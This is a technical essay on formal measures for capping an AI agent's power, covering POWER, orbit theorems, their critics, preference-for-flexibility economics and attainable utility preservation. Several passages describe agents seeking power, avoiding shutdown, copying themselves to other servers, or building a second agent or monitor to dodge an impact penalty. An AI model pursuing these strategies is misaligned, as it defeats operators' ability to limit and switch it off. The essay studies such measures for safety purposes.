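*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) studies decision problems in which the decision-maker doesn't know about some of the available actions. It distinguishes a possibly huge space of potential actions from the much smaller set of useful ones. In a video game, the potential actions might include every combination of keystrokes, mouse movements and eye movements in front of a webcam, while a first-time player thinks only of the arrow keys. The paper's practical example is a humanoid robot with more than 20 degrees of freedom. Its designers can program a few basic actions by hand, such as walking on level ground, but not the actions needed in general situations, such as walking on uneven rocks.

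A designer might try to avoid omissions by listing every action the agent could take, not just the useful ones. A software agent acts only by sending text, code or commands, so "send any message of up to 10,000 characters" covers paying, borrowing and persuading. But the designer then has to specify what each message would lead to, including which messages would persuade which employee. The password problem also returns, because some message contains the right password. A full list gives readings that are too high, whereas a short list of useful actions tends to give readings that are too low.

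The designer could instead start with a short list and search for what is missing, for example by paying testers to find ways round the cap. Halpern and colleagues model such a search with a special "explore" action that has some probability of revealing a new action. Whether the decision-maker can learn to act almost optimally depends on that probability. If it is too low, no method can guarantee success, even if the decision-maker knows that exactly one action is missing and how much it is worth. If it is somewhat higher, success may take exponential time. The time becomes polynomial only when the probability is high enough.

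Testers can search forever and still miss a conversion. Suppose one conversion has not been counted, and the chance of finding it is 1/4 on the first try, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on, because the testers try their best ideas first. The chance that they never find it is 1/2. If the chances are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they will eventually find it, but there is a 1% chance that they still haven't after 99 tries. Halpern and colleagues add that someone who has found five actions may not know whether a sixth exists. A designer whose testers have stopped finding conversions is in the same position. The testers' failure to find more is good evidence that none remain only if they would probably have found one that was there.

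### Whether this asks less than a table of exchange rates

The alternative is a holdings cap that converts every resource into a common unit and limits the total. One number per resource is often not enough for this conversion. When it is enough, the cap requires much less information than the model, which requires the result, delay and probability of every action in every state.

Some conversions depend on what else the agent holds. *A mathematical theory of resources* (2014) borrows the term *catalysis* from chemistry for cases where nobody can turn a into b, but anyone who also has c can turn a and c into b and c. One of its examples is squaring the circle. Nobody can turn a circle into a square of the same area with compass and straightedge alone, but someone who already has another circle and a square of equal area can. For an agent, the catalyst might be a verified business account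 with a supplier who sells only to account holders. An agent with the account can exchange cash for work at one for one without using the account up, while an agent without it can't buy any work, so no single exchange rate is right for both. An MDP can represent this by making the purchase available only in states where the agent has the account.

Conversion rates can also depend on quantity. If a supplier gives large discounts on large orders, two agents with 5 units of cash each can buy less in total than one agent with 10. *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* (2015) covers such economies of scale, along with catalysis and rates of conversion, in a general mathematical theory. A table that handled discounts, catalysts and delays would need a rate for each combination of holdings, so it would contain much of what the model contains.

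The model still has to be more detailed, because it must also describe what the agent can achieve with its resources after converting them. But the designer doesn't have to work out how much compute a favour owed by a supplier is worth, though they still have to know what the supplier would do for the agent.

A holdings cap misses resources that nobody listed, such as the favour, while an option cap misses uses that nobody modelled, even for well-known resources. If the model has no market for compute or work, an agent with 4 units of compute and a million units of cash has a POWER of 0.80 and passes the option cap. A limit on cash would stop that agent even if nobody knew what the cash could buy.

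The designer could fix the model by adding an invented action that turns cash into compute on generous terms, so that any error makes the reading too high instead of too low. But the designer would then have to choose an exchange rate between cash and compute.

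## How the reading depends on the goals being averaged

Even if the model includes every conversion, POWER can't be calculated until someone chooses a goal distribution. That choice can affect the reading as much as a large change in the agent's holdings. The table gives POWER under six goal distributions, both for the agent with 4 units of compute and for the agent that also has 6 units of cash. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a project that a row leaves out earns 0.

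| What the goals reward | 4 compute | 4 compute, 6 cash |
|---|---|---|
| Projects 1 to 4, with independent uniform rewards | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All ten projects, with independent uniform rewards | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| One project, picked at random from the ten | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Every project except one, picked at random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Project 2 only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Project 8 only | 0 | 1.00 |

A cap of 0.80 allows the agent with cash if the goals concern only projects 1 to 4, but stops it if they cover all ten. If the goals concern only project 2, the cap stops both agents, including the one with no cash.

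A rule-maker who is unsure which distribution to use could mix them, but the outcome then depends on the weights. Suppose a tenth of the weight goes to goals that cover all ten projects and the rest to goals that cover only the first four. The cash then raises the reading from 0.80 to 0.81. Under a cap of 0.82, the agent with cash passes unless the broader goals have more than about 18% of the weight.

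The reading also depends on how the modeler describes the states. Suppose the modeler splits project 4 into seven distinguishable variants, each with its own independent reward. The agent without cash can now reach ten outcomes, and its POWER rises from 0.80 to 0.91 although its holdings are the same. Merging projects has the opposite effect. If the modeler treats projects 5 to 10 as a single outcome, the POWER of the agent with cash drops from 0.91 to 0.83.

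Splitting project 4 raises the reading this much only because each goal's values for the variants are unrelated. If each goal's values for the seven variants were within 0.01 of one another, the reading would rise by at most 0.01. But someone would then have to judge how similar the variants are, and a simple count of outcomes was so hard to fix because fixing it required the same judgement.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution of goals. They note that a suitable distribution gives the highest possible POWER even to a state the agent can never leave. In the ten-project example, if the goals reward only project 8, an agent that has finished project 8 and must stay there has a POWER of 1, while an agent that can still choose among projects 1 to 4 has a POWER of 0.

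### Moving the rewards around

Turner and colleagues reply that such distributions are never a majority of the rearrangements of a given distribution. Their argument starts with a *permutation*, a rule that reassigns the rewards among the states. Swapping projects 1 and 8, for instance, turns a goal that rewards only project 8 into one that rewards only project 1. Applying the same permutation to every goal in a distribution gives a new distribution. The *orbit* of a distribution is the set of all distributions that permutations can produce from it.

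Next, we compare what the agent can do from two states, s and s′. For each policy, we record how much discounted time the agent would spend in each state. State s contains a copy of the options at s′ if swapping some pairs of states turns every record available from s′ into a record available from s. Under the theorem, we can ignore records at s′ that are not the single best choice for any goal.

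If s contains such a copy, then for every discount factor and every distribution with bounded rewards,

$$\big|\{\mathcal D'\in O:\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D'}(s)>\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D'}(s')\}\big|\ \ge\ \big|\{\mathcal D'\in O:\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D'}(s)<\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D'}(s')\}\big|$$

Here O is the orbit, and the vertical bars count its members. In the proof, the swap turns every distribution that gives s′ more POWER than s into one that gives s more, and it never turns two distributions into the same one. So at least half of the orbit gives s at least as much POWER as s′.

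The theorem is useful for comparing two agents when neither one's options include the other's. For example, one agent might be able to complete only projects 1 to 4, and another only projects 8 and 9. Swapping 8 with 1 and 9 with 2 turns the second agent's options into projects 1 and 2, which the first agent can also complete, so the first agent has at least as much POWER for most distributions in every orbit. The theorem isn't needed to compare the agents with and without cash, because the agent with cash can complete everything the other can.

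One goal rewards only project 8. Moving its reward from project to project gives ten distributions. The agent with four projects has more POWER under four of them, the agent with two has more under two, and they tie under the other four. Moving the reward to a state in which no project is finished adds only ties, because neither agent can return to such a state.

The theorem holds here, but one of the two exceptions is the distribution we started with. If project 8 is the one that would do damage, the agent that can complete it has a POWER of 1 and the agent that can't has a POWER of 0. A rule-maker who relied on what holds for most relabellings would therefore watch the wrong agent. Turner and colleagues note that "most" weights every member of the orbit equally, although designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

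### An ordering without a number

The theorem therefore orders two states in a way that holds for most relabellings of the goals. A cap has to compare one agent's reading with a fixed number, which the theorem doesn't supply. Multiplying every reward by 0.1 reduces every reading to a tenth but leaves the ordering the same. Even if rewards are kept between 0 and 1, the reading depends on how they are distributed. Independent uniform rewards and a reward for one random project both rank an agent with more projects above an agent with fewer, but the agent without cash has a reading of 0.80 under the first and 0.40 under the second.

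Turner and colleagues also warn that the ordering holds only for one pair of states at a time. Suppose a third agent can complete only project 10, and the goal gives every state a different reward. An agent's POWER is then the reward of its best project. The agent with four projects has more POWER than the agent with two in two-thirds of the relabellings, and the agent with two has more than the agent with one equally often. But all three rank in that order in only 8 of every 21 relabellings, or 38%.

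The ordering holds without exception when rewards are independent and follow the same distribution in every state. Relabelling the states then leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member, and a result that holds for at least half of the orbit must hold for that member. This is an advantage of independent uniform rewards, but under them, splitting project 4 into seven variants raises the reading to 0.91.

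The theorem also requires an exact match between options, and randomness can easily break that match. Suppose attempts at projects 1 to 4 each fail one time in ten, while attempts at projects 8 and 9 never fail. No swap can turn a certain outcome into a risky one, so the theorem no longer ranks the two agents. Turner and colleagues list this kind of irregular randomness as a limitation of their results.

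### Agents that don't optimise

Turner and colleagues also proved, under similar conditions, that keeping more options open is optimal for most relabellings of the goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended this result to agents that don't choose optimally. They consider any decision-maker with adjustable settings, such as a training process that takes a reward function and produces an agent. The decision-maker is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some permutation turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely.

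If n permutations each turn every setting that favours A into one that favours B, and no two of them produce the same setting, then each orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as favour A. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where the player can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. Three different utilities, say 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Dying is the best outcome in two of these and surviving is best in four, so n is 2.

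The value of n depends on what the rewards attach to. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent will leave the first room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They begin with an agent that maximises the reward of whatever screen it sees at step 1,000. For this agent, n is the number of screens it can see only by leaving, divided by the number it can see by staying and rounded down. This number is large because scores, inventories and rooms combine into many different screens. They also consider a training algorithm that can explore three more rooms and earns reward for the items it collects. For this algorithm, they show only that at least as many settings favour leaving as favour staying.

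Describing the outcomes differently can reverse the tendency. In the ten-project example, six projects need cash and four don't, so for an agent that maximises reward, most relabellings favour a project that needs cash. If the model splits project 4 into seven variants, ten outcomes need no cash and six do, so most relabellings favour an outcome that needs no cash.

The theorem also requires every permuted setting to be one that the decision-maker could have. A rule-maker who wanted a realistic goal distribution would exclude many goals as implausible. The permutations might then lead to excluded goals, and the theorem would no longer apply.

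### Thorstad's critique

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to counting relabellings at all. He argues that these theorems assume too little about the people who design AI systems. An agent acts on the goals it has, so a relabelling affects its behaviour only if its designers or environment could realistically have given it the relabelled goals. He imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of the correct moral ranking place another option above helping her, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably moral agent not to help.

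That objection is weaker against a cap, because a cap doesn't depend on the agent having any of the goals the cap tests. But Thorstad's other argument applies fully to caps. The theorems imply that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, partly because models often represent shutdown as one state with no way out. Thorstad replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Inside Dreamland, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, but it only does harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options available elsewhere. By the same theorems, most goals then favour going there.

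A cap on POWER would also give absurd results in Dreamland. With independent uniform rewards, an agent in a single shutdown state has a POWER of 0.5. In a Dreamland of 1,000 states where it can also stay put, its POWER is 0.999. A cap of 0.80 would therefore allow a working agent with 4 units of compute but forbid an agent that can only dream.

Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems have two replies. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the threat by teaching agents about it. Or they could insist that a sophisticated agent would value the Dreamland states almost equally, but then they would have to stop counting states and look at how agents evaluate them. The second reply works for a cap. If every goal gives all 1,000 states rewards within 0.01 of one another, POWER in Dreamland is at most 0.51. But this corrects the reading by changing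 which goals are averaged, so the rule-maker would have to defend that choice.

### Goals that favour no outcome

A rule-maker might hope to avoid choosing which goals to average by treating every outcome alike. Tarsney examines this approach for agents with random goals, where every reassignment of utilities among the outcomes is equally likely. He also assumes that the distribution rules out no range of goals and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Under these assumptions, if one situation offers a relabelled copy of every prospect that a second offers, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the first as the second. This result resembles the orbit theorem, but it concerns the probability of a choice rather than the size of a reading.

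But Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations can predict choices in this way for every such distribution. His counterexample can be stated using the ten projects. One agent can veto a project, and one of the other nine is then picked with equal probability. Another agent can favour a project, giving that project a 3 in 12 chance and each of the others a 1 in 12 chance. The table gives each agent's POWER under two kinds of goals.

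| Goals | Agent that can veto | Agent that can favour |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy to please": every project but one is worth 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| "Hard to please": only one project is worth 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The veto is worth more with easy-to-please goals because it removes the only bad outcome, while the ability to raise the chance of the one good outcome is worth more with hard-to-please goals. In both rows the exceptional project is equally likely to be any of the ten, so relabelling the projects leaves both distributions unchanged, and the orbit theorem can't settle the disagreement. A cap of 0.80 would stop both agents in the first row and allow both in the second. Both distributions exclude most goals, which Tarsney's assumptions don't permit, but arbitrarily close distributions satisfy the assumptions and give almost the same readings.

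Tarsney concludes that a notion of power based only on first principles will either leave some situations unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. A cap doesn't have to predict choices. But he adds that claims about how much more likely an agent is to choose power generally need precise assumptions about the distribution. The numbers in the table also need these assumptions.

The choice of goals matters less when an agent is extremely powerful. Tarsney points out that an agent able to bring about any outcome with certainty is in the best possible position whatever its goals. If it can do so in one step and keep the outcome, it also has the highest possible POWER under every goal distribution, so it would always exceed a cap set as a share of that maximum. But if the goals covered only projects 1 to 4, the agent with 4 units of compute and no cash would also exceed the cap, because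 it already has the highest POWER those goals allow.

### Inferring goals from choices

Economists have approached the same problem from the other direction. They start with a person's choices between sets of options and ask which future tastes would explain them. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who consider a set at least as good as any of its subsets, and who may prefer two sets combined to either set alone. He represented this taste for flexibility as a sum:

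$$U(A)=\sum_k \max_{a\in A}u_k(a)$$

A is the set of options, and u<sub>k</sub>(a) is the value of option a to someone with taste k. The person doesn't yet know which taste they will have, but expects to pick the best option for it once they know it. Replacing tastes with reward functions and options with policies gives the same form as average optimal value, with each goal's weight included in u<sub>k</sub>.

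Later work brings the two even closer. Nehring (1999) characterised people who maximise the expected value of the best option available to them. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's approach to repeated decisions. Its representations are Bellman equations, which relate the value of a situation to the values of the situations that can follow. Optimal value in an MDP also satisfies a Bellman equation.

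However, choices between sets of options don't determine Kreps's tastes uniquely. Someone who ranks sets of projects purely by size could be averaging over independent uniform rewards or over a reward for one random project, since both produce that ranking. No choice between sets would reveal which, although the two give different readings for almost every set.

Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed in 2001 that choices reveal much more if the options can include lotteries. Suppose someone can pick one of two offers. The first is a choice between projects 1 and 8. The second is a choice between project 8 and a coin flip that decides between projects 1 and 2. If each goal rewards one random project, both offers are worth 0.20. With independent uniform rewards, the first is worth 0.67 and the second 0.65. A person who strictly prefers the first offer therefore can't be averaging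 over goals that each reward one random project.

If every future taste values a lottery at its expected utility, enough choices of this kind determine the set of tastes, and how the person combines them, almost uniquely. The original conditions were not quite sufficient. A later correction, *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and colleagues, 2007), gave counterexamples for two of the original paper's three representations and strengthened the conditions. One of the two was the additive representation, the one that resembles average optimal value.

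The choices still don't separate an option's value under a goal from the probability of that goal. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, identified this gap in the existing representations. A 10% chance of a goal under which project 8 is worth 1 adds 0.1 to the average, and so does a 20% chance of a goal under which it is worth 0.5. The difference matters if the rule-maker keeps the values but replaces the goal's probability with an expert's estimate of 30%. Project 8 then adds 0.3 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, and the original choices don't show which case applies.

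Sadowski's solution is to observe how a person's choices change with outside information. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), the published version, proves that these changes reveal the probability of each taste, given the information, exactly when the choices satisfy one further condition.

All of these methods need many choices between sets of options. The agent's own choices wouldn't be enough for a cap, because a cap has to hold even if the agent's goals change or nobody has identified them correctly. The rule-maker would have to supply the choices instead, by judging which sets of outcomes, including lotteries, would be more dangerous for an agent to be able to reach.

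## Ways to choose the goals, and what each gives up

Inferring someone's weights from their choices between sets of outcomes takes very many choices, so researchers usually start from a ready-made set of goals. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on relative reachability, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure can include people's preferences in how it describes the world, how it weights the options, or both. The sets of goals researchers use range from randomly drawn goals, which use almost no information about preferences, to a list of outcomes that someone has decided to forbid.

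### Goals drawn at random

Turner's early experiments with attainable utility preservation, his penalty on changes in what an agent can attain, used goals that gave each state a random reward. The rule-maker only has to supply a description of the states, a probability distribution for the rewards, and the number of goals to draw. Turner said on AXRP that he hoped an agent that kept its ability to pursue many random goals might also, almost by accident, keep its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. When he wrote the paper in 2019, he had no formal account of why this would work. His informal answer was that abilities tend to rise and fall together. For example, an agent that dies can't achieve anything, and an agent that gets faster can do most things better.

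For the same reason, a few random goals are enough to detect a general-purpose resource. If the rewards for the ten projects are independent and uniform, the 6 units of cash help with the 60% of goals whose best project is among projects 5 to 10. A single random goal therefore fails to detect the cash 40% of the time, but five random goals all fail only about 1% of the time.

Narrow gains are much harder to detect. Suppose the agent with projects 1 to 4 obtains a key that opens only project 8. A random goal registers the key only if it ranks project 8 above the other four, which happens one time in five, and POWER rises from 0.80 to 0.83. The rule-maker needs 14 random goals for a 95% chance that at least one registers the key. If the agent can already reach 1,000 outcomes, the rule-maker needs about 3,000 goals to detect one more with the same confidence. Even when the goals register project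 8, POWER rises by the same amount as it would for any other single project, however dangerous project 8 is.

A more detailed description of the world makes this worse. If the states record the position of every air molecule, most of the variation in a random goal's rewards will come from those positions. Random goals are therefore best for early testing in a model that already leaves out irrelevant detail, when nobody knows yet what an agent might do with a new resource.

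### Survival as a stand-in for power

The rule-maker could replace the random goals with the single goal of staying switched on, which helps with almost any other goal. In 2020, Turner considered a reward function that gives 1 at every step while the agent is active and 0 otherwise. He thought it was a pretty good proxy for power, because an agent that accumulates resources, avoids deactivation or takes over the world becomes better able to survive. This reward function also requires no information about human values.

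Under this goal, POWER is the discounted share of future steps in which the agent would still be running if it did everything it could to keep running. If the operator has a 1% chance of switching the agent off at each step and the agent can't affect that, its POWER at γ = 0.99 is 0.50. If 6 units of cash will rent a backup server that halves the risk, the agent with cash has a POWER of 0.67. But if nobody sells anything that helps the agent keep running, both agents have a POWER of 0.50, even though only one of them can complete project 10.

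Someone also has to define what counts as the agent running. If a copy on another server doesn't count, the agent can spread copies of itself without raising the measure of what it could achieve.

Turner himself objected that a very capable agent could exploit the difference between surviving and achieving its goal. The agent could build a machine that watches it and, if the agent starts pursuing survival for its own sake, limits it to the level of survival it could originally have attained. The agent's measured ability to survive would then stay the same, while its ability to achieve its actual goal could grow enormously. A similar trick could work against random goals.

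The survival goal is more useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether an operator can still switch the agent off. If the operator plans to stop the agent after 100 steps, its POWER under this goal should be 0.63 at γ = 0.99. A higher value means the agent has some way to last longer in the model.

### The agent's own objective

Turner proposed closing the loophole by using the agent's own objective, R, as the test goal. He argued that an agent gains power to achieve its own goal better, so a test based on R would measure any such gain and leave no gap between the two goals to exploit. This also removes the need to specify a distribution over goals, because the operator has already written R down and R gets all the weight.

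He turned this into a penalty that the agent pays for each action *a* it takes in state *s*, compared with doing nothing, written ∅. The final version of the formula is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}\big[V^*_R(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s''\sim T(s,\varnothing)}\big[V^*_R(s'')\big],\ 0\Big)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

T(s, a) is the probability distribution of the next state after action *a*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Q*<sub>R</sub>(s, ∅) is the value of doing nothing for one step and acting optimally afterwards. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus this penalty.

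Turner reached this version by correcting an earlier one in three ways. The numerator leaves out the reward the agent collects immediately, since otherwise the agent would be penalized for any extra reward it earned. The maximum with 0 means the agent is penalized only for increases in what it can attain, so it can use up an opportunity without penalty. The denominator is the value the agent would lose by idling for one step. Turner added it because he thought the last gains in attainable value, though small, were the most likely to involve taking power away from people.

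The agent with 4 units of compute has an objective that pays *n* points, once, for completing project *n*, and γ is 0.9. It can complete project 4 now for 4 points, or spend a step earning 6 units of cash and then complete project 10, which is worth 9 points after discounting. Completing project 4 carries no penalty, because the agent then has nothing left to gain. Earning the cash raises the value of the next state from 9 to 10, and idling for a step lowers the value by 0.9, so the penalty is λ × 1/0.9, or 1.11λ. With λ = 5, earning the cash first is worth only 9 − 5.6 = 3.4 points, so the agent completes project 4. Turner was aiming for this result, in which the agent does some useful work without acquiring new resources.

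But because of the denominator, the penalty is exactly λ/γ whenever neither the best available action nor idling brings an immediate reward. The penalty for buying a pencil is then the same as for buying a data centre, if each is the best next step towards the agent's objective. If an agent can only do project 4 and has to spend one step setting up first, then with λ = 5 it would incur a penalty of 5.6 for the setup to earn 3.6 points, so it does nothing.

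Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more general form of this worry. He asked what it would mean to optimise for curing cancer without becoming more able to optimise for it. The only interpretation he could find was that the agent should take whatever reward it can get immediately. Such an agent would be nearly useless for long tasks, and it would be safe only if taking immediate reward is safe.

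The own-objective approach doesn't work for capping the level of POWER. An agent that is certain to be able to complete project 3, and has that as its objective, has a POWER of 1 with or without the cash. A cap of 1 would therefore forbid nothing, and any lower cap would forbid the agent from having the ability to do its job reliably.

It also depends on the agent pursuing the written objective. Suppose the operator wrote "complete project 3" but training produced an agent that aims for project 8. The 6 units of cash take the agent from being unable to complete project 8 to being certain to complete it, yet the penalty is 0 because the cash makes no difference to project 3. Turner told AXRP that limiting an agent's impact doesn't address inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its designers intended. His 2023 criticism of treating reward functions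 as goals also matters much more here than for other goal sets, because this formula assumes that the agent pursues R.

Even an agent with the right objective can cause a catastrophe without incurring the penalty, because some catastrophes don't increase the agent's power. Turner told Krakovna that he designed the formula with power-seeking agents in mind, and he accepted that critics had good arguments against these equations. She replied with the example of an AI system that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. If the resulting pandemic doesn't help the system design viruses, the formula penalises it for reading biology textbooks but not for the pandemic. Stuart Armstrong also found that an agent could avoid the penalty by building a second agent to restrain the first.

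The formula makes most sense for a planning program that explicitly maximises an objective its designers wrote, because they then know R and can accept an agent that avoids long preparations.

### A list of forbidden outcomes

A rule-maker who knows which outcomes would be unacceptable can simply list them. Let F be the set of states in which any of them has happened. The cap then requires that no policy reaches F with more than a small probability ε:

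$$\max_\pi\ \Pr(\text{the agent reaches } F \mid s,\pi)\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

This doesn't look like an average over goals, but it is POWER with all the weight on one goal. That goal gives a reward of 1 to every state in F and 0 to every other state, and the model treats F as permanent, so an agent that enters it stays there. If the agent first enters F at step N, its discounted rewards add up to γ<sup>N</sup>/(1 − γ). POWER multiplies this by (1 − γ)/γ, which gives

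$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,N-1}\big]$$

where γ<sup>N−1</sup> counts as 0 if the agent never enters F. As γ approaches 1, this becomes the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach F. Krakovna made the same connection on AXRP when she described reaching a particular state as a special case of satisfying a reward function. She added that a measure can look at sets of states as well as single ones.

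Formal verification tools already compute this probability. PRISM and Storm are probabilistic model checkers, programs that verify properties of systems whose behaviour is partly random. Given a finite MDP, they find the smallest numbers p(s) that satisfy

$$p(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in F\\[2pt] \max_a\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,p(s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The smallest solution is needed because an agent may be able to wait in the same state forever. Waiting adds the equation p(s) = p(s), which any number satisfies, even though waiting never gets the agent to F.

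Suppose, for example, that the list forbids only project 8, and the agent can reach it only through a supplier who accepts 1 in 1,000 of its orders. After each refusal, there is a 10% chance that the operator notices and stops the agent. The equation is then p = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.9 × p, so p is 0.0099. That is just under a limit of 1%, even though each order has only a 0.1% chance of success. If the operator weren't watching, the agent could keep ordering until the supplier accepted, and p would be 1.

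If there are several forbidden outcomes, the rule-maker can give each one its own limit. The chance of reaching at least one of them is never more than the sum of the separate maximum chances, so 20 limits of 0.05% guarantee an overall limit of 1%. The size of the model is harder to deal with, because a model with just 30 independent yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states.

Unlike a list of capped resources, a list of outcomes covers any resource that helps the agent reach a listed outcome. But the agent can become able to reach every unlisted outcome without affecting the reading. If only project 8 is on the list, an agent that can complete only the other nine has a reading of 0. The rule-maker also has to describe each outcome in terms the model uses, which is easier for "deletes the backups" than for "causes a pandemic". The list therefore works best for a few severe outcomes that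 engineers can define precisely.

### Goals people plausibly have

The rule-maker could cover more than a short list by collecting and weighting the goals that people have or might give an agent. Unlike random goals, these would mostly not depend on the air molecules. They could also distinguish cases that look physically alike. On AXRP, Krakovna mentioned Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the water was ordinary, but it matters if the water was special in some way. She wasn't sure how much she liked the example, but she thought it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to build a measure without any information about people's preferences.

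The obvious choice, weighting goals by how common they are, gives little weight to dangerous goals because they tend to be uncommon. If 95% of users want one of projects 1 to 4 and 5% want project 8, the 6 units of cash raise the reading from 0.95 to 1.00. If only one user in 10,000 wants project 8, the cash raises the reading by 0.0001, which is too small to show up in any realistic estimate. The rule-maker could instead weight goals by the harm they would do, but then project 8 would get most of the weight and the measure would be close to a list of forbidden outcomes.

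It also matters whose ability the measure tests. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan suggested to Turner that breaking a vase seems bad because people can no longer use it, not because the robot can't. Turner agreed that researchers measure the robot's abilities partly because they know which actions the robot has, whereas a person's actions are hard to specify. But he argued that the robot's abilities and people's are connected, because if people can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much worse off people can become. This assumes that the robot's ability to achieve a goal roughly matches the person's, and Turner noted that a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person.

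A cap may be useful even if somebody has to learn people's preferences anyway and could simply make them the agent's objective. Krakovna tentatively suggested that a separate term for limiting impact would make the agent's reward function easier to interpret. A cap can also use much rougher information. The rule-maker has to know that people wouldn't want an agent to be able to complete project 8, but doesn't need to know how an agent should trade one user's project 2 against another's project 3.

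Goals collected from people suit an agent that serves many users and whose operator has records of what they ask for, unless the agent's worst possible use is one that nobody has asked for yet.

### The worst case over all goals

A rule-maker who doesn't trust any set of goals could consider every possible goal and use the highest reading. This fails as a cap on a level because one possible goal gives every state a reward of 1. Under that goal, every agent has the highest possible reading, including an agent that is switched off.

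The worst case therefore has to apply to changes. Let s be the state that follows from the agent's action and s′ the state that would have followed from doing nothing. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest change for any goal is

$$D(s,s')=\max_R\ (1-\gamma)\,\big|V^*_R(s)-V^*_R(s')\big|$$

Suppose the agent permanently scratches a desk. One of the goals gives 1 to every state in which the desk is unscratched and 0 to every other state. From s′, where the desk is still unscratched, the agent could keep it that way and collect 1 at every step, but from s it can never collect anything. The change is 1, the highest possible value, so taking over a data centre can't score any higher than scratching the desk. The same is true of any detail that the agent permanently changes but could have preserved, so a strict limit on D would forbid all such changes.

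If somebody could repair the desk in k steps, the goal that rewards an unscratched desk would change by 1 − γ<sup>k</sup>. At γ = 0.99, that is 0.01 for a repair that takes one step and 0.63 for one that takes 100. The worst case therefore depends on how long a change takes to undo, not on how much anyone minds it. Filan illustrated the problem on AXRP with a butterfly whose flapping wings may change the weather all over the world a year later, and a person who deliberately steers a hurricane into an important city. Both change the world permanently, but only the second seems like the kind of effect a limit should prevent.

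*Towards a New Impact Measure* also considers every utility function that a computer could calculate. One of its theorems states that if an action changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal, it also changes how well the agent could achieve some other goal. If the agent is now better placed to achieve its own goal, it must expect some favourable observation to be more likely than before. Any other goal that gives a high score to that observation has then become easier too. So a measure that includes all goals will always detect when an agent prepares for its task. The post adds up the changes with weights instead of using the largest one, so that a scratched desk doesn't count as the worst thing that could happen, but someone has to choose those weights.

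Using the worst case is practical where people can undo everything quickly, such as in a simulation that the operator can restore from a saved copy. A limit on D then effectively bars the agent from doing anything that restoring the copy can't undo.

### Values, safety and usefulness

Shah argued in 2019 that it is hard for any impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and still let the AI system do useful things. He thought researchers had concentrated on the first two requirements and had little to say about the third. As an example, he described an agent that can get a reward of at most 1 from its objective but receives a penalty of 2 for taking any action. This penalty doesn't depend on human values and prevents the agent from causing any catastrophe, but the agent never acts. Krakovna told AXRP that she largely agreed with Shah that a measure can't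 be both useful and independent of values.

The table applies the six goal sets to an agent that starts with projects 1 to 4 and whose job is to complete project 3. Project 7 is harmless, and project 8 would be a disaster. The numbers are changes in POWER, with rewards between 0 and 1.

| Goal set | Gains 6 cash | Gains only project 7 | Gains only project 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random goals (independent uniform rewards) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
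| Survival, if nothing for sale helps it stay on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent's own objective | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbidden outcomes (project 8) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| People's goals (5% want project 8, none want 5 to 7, 9 or 10) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Worst case over all goals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the two goal sets that contain information about people's values distinguish project 7 from project 8. Both projects in this model are final states that the agent reaches in one step, so swapping their names would leave the model unchanged. A measure based only on the model's structure must therefore give both the same score. It can allow both projects, which isn't safe, or forbid both, which rules out a harmless project. If every useful project had the same structure as project 8, a measure that forbade project 8 would leave the agent with nothing useful to do.

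Shah didn't claim to have proved that the three requirements always conflict, and this argument doesn't prove it for the real world. Catastrophes might differ in structure from useful results, for example because an agent can cause them only after it gains a great deal of power. Turner hoped so, and conjectured that badly designed goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give agents a reason to seek power. If he is right, a measure that detects gains in power could prevent most catastrophes without any information about values. He also warned against concluding too early that something is impossible because nobody has seen how to do it, and pointed out that critics hadn't yet produced an example of a terrible outcome with low measured impact.

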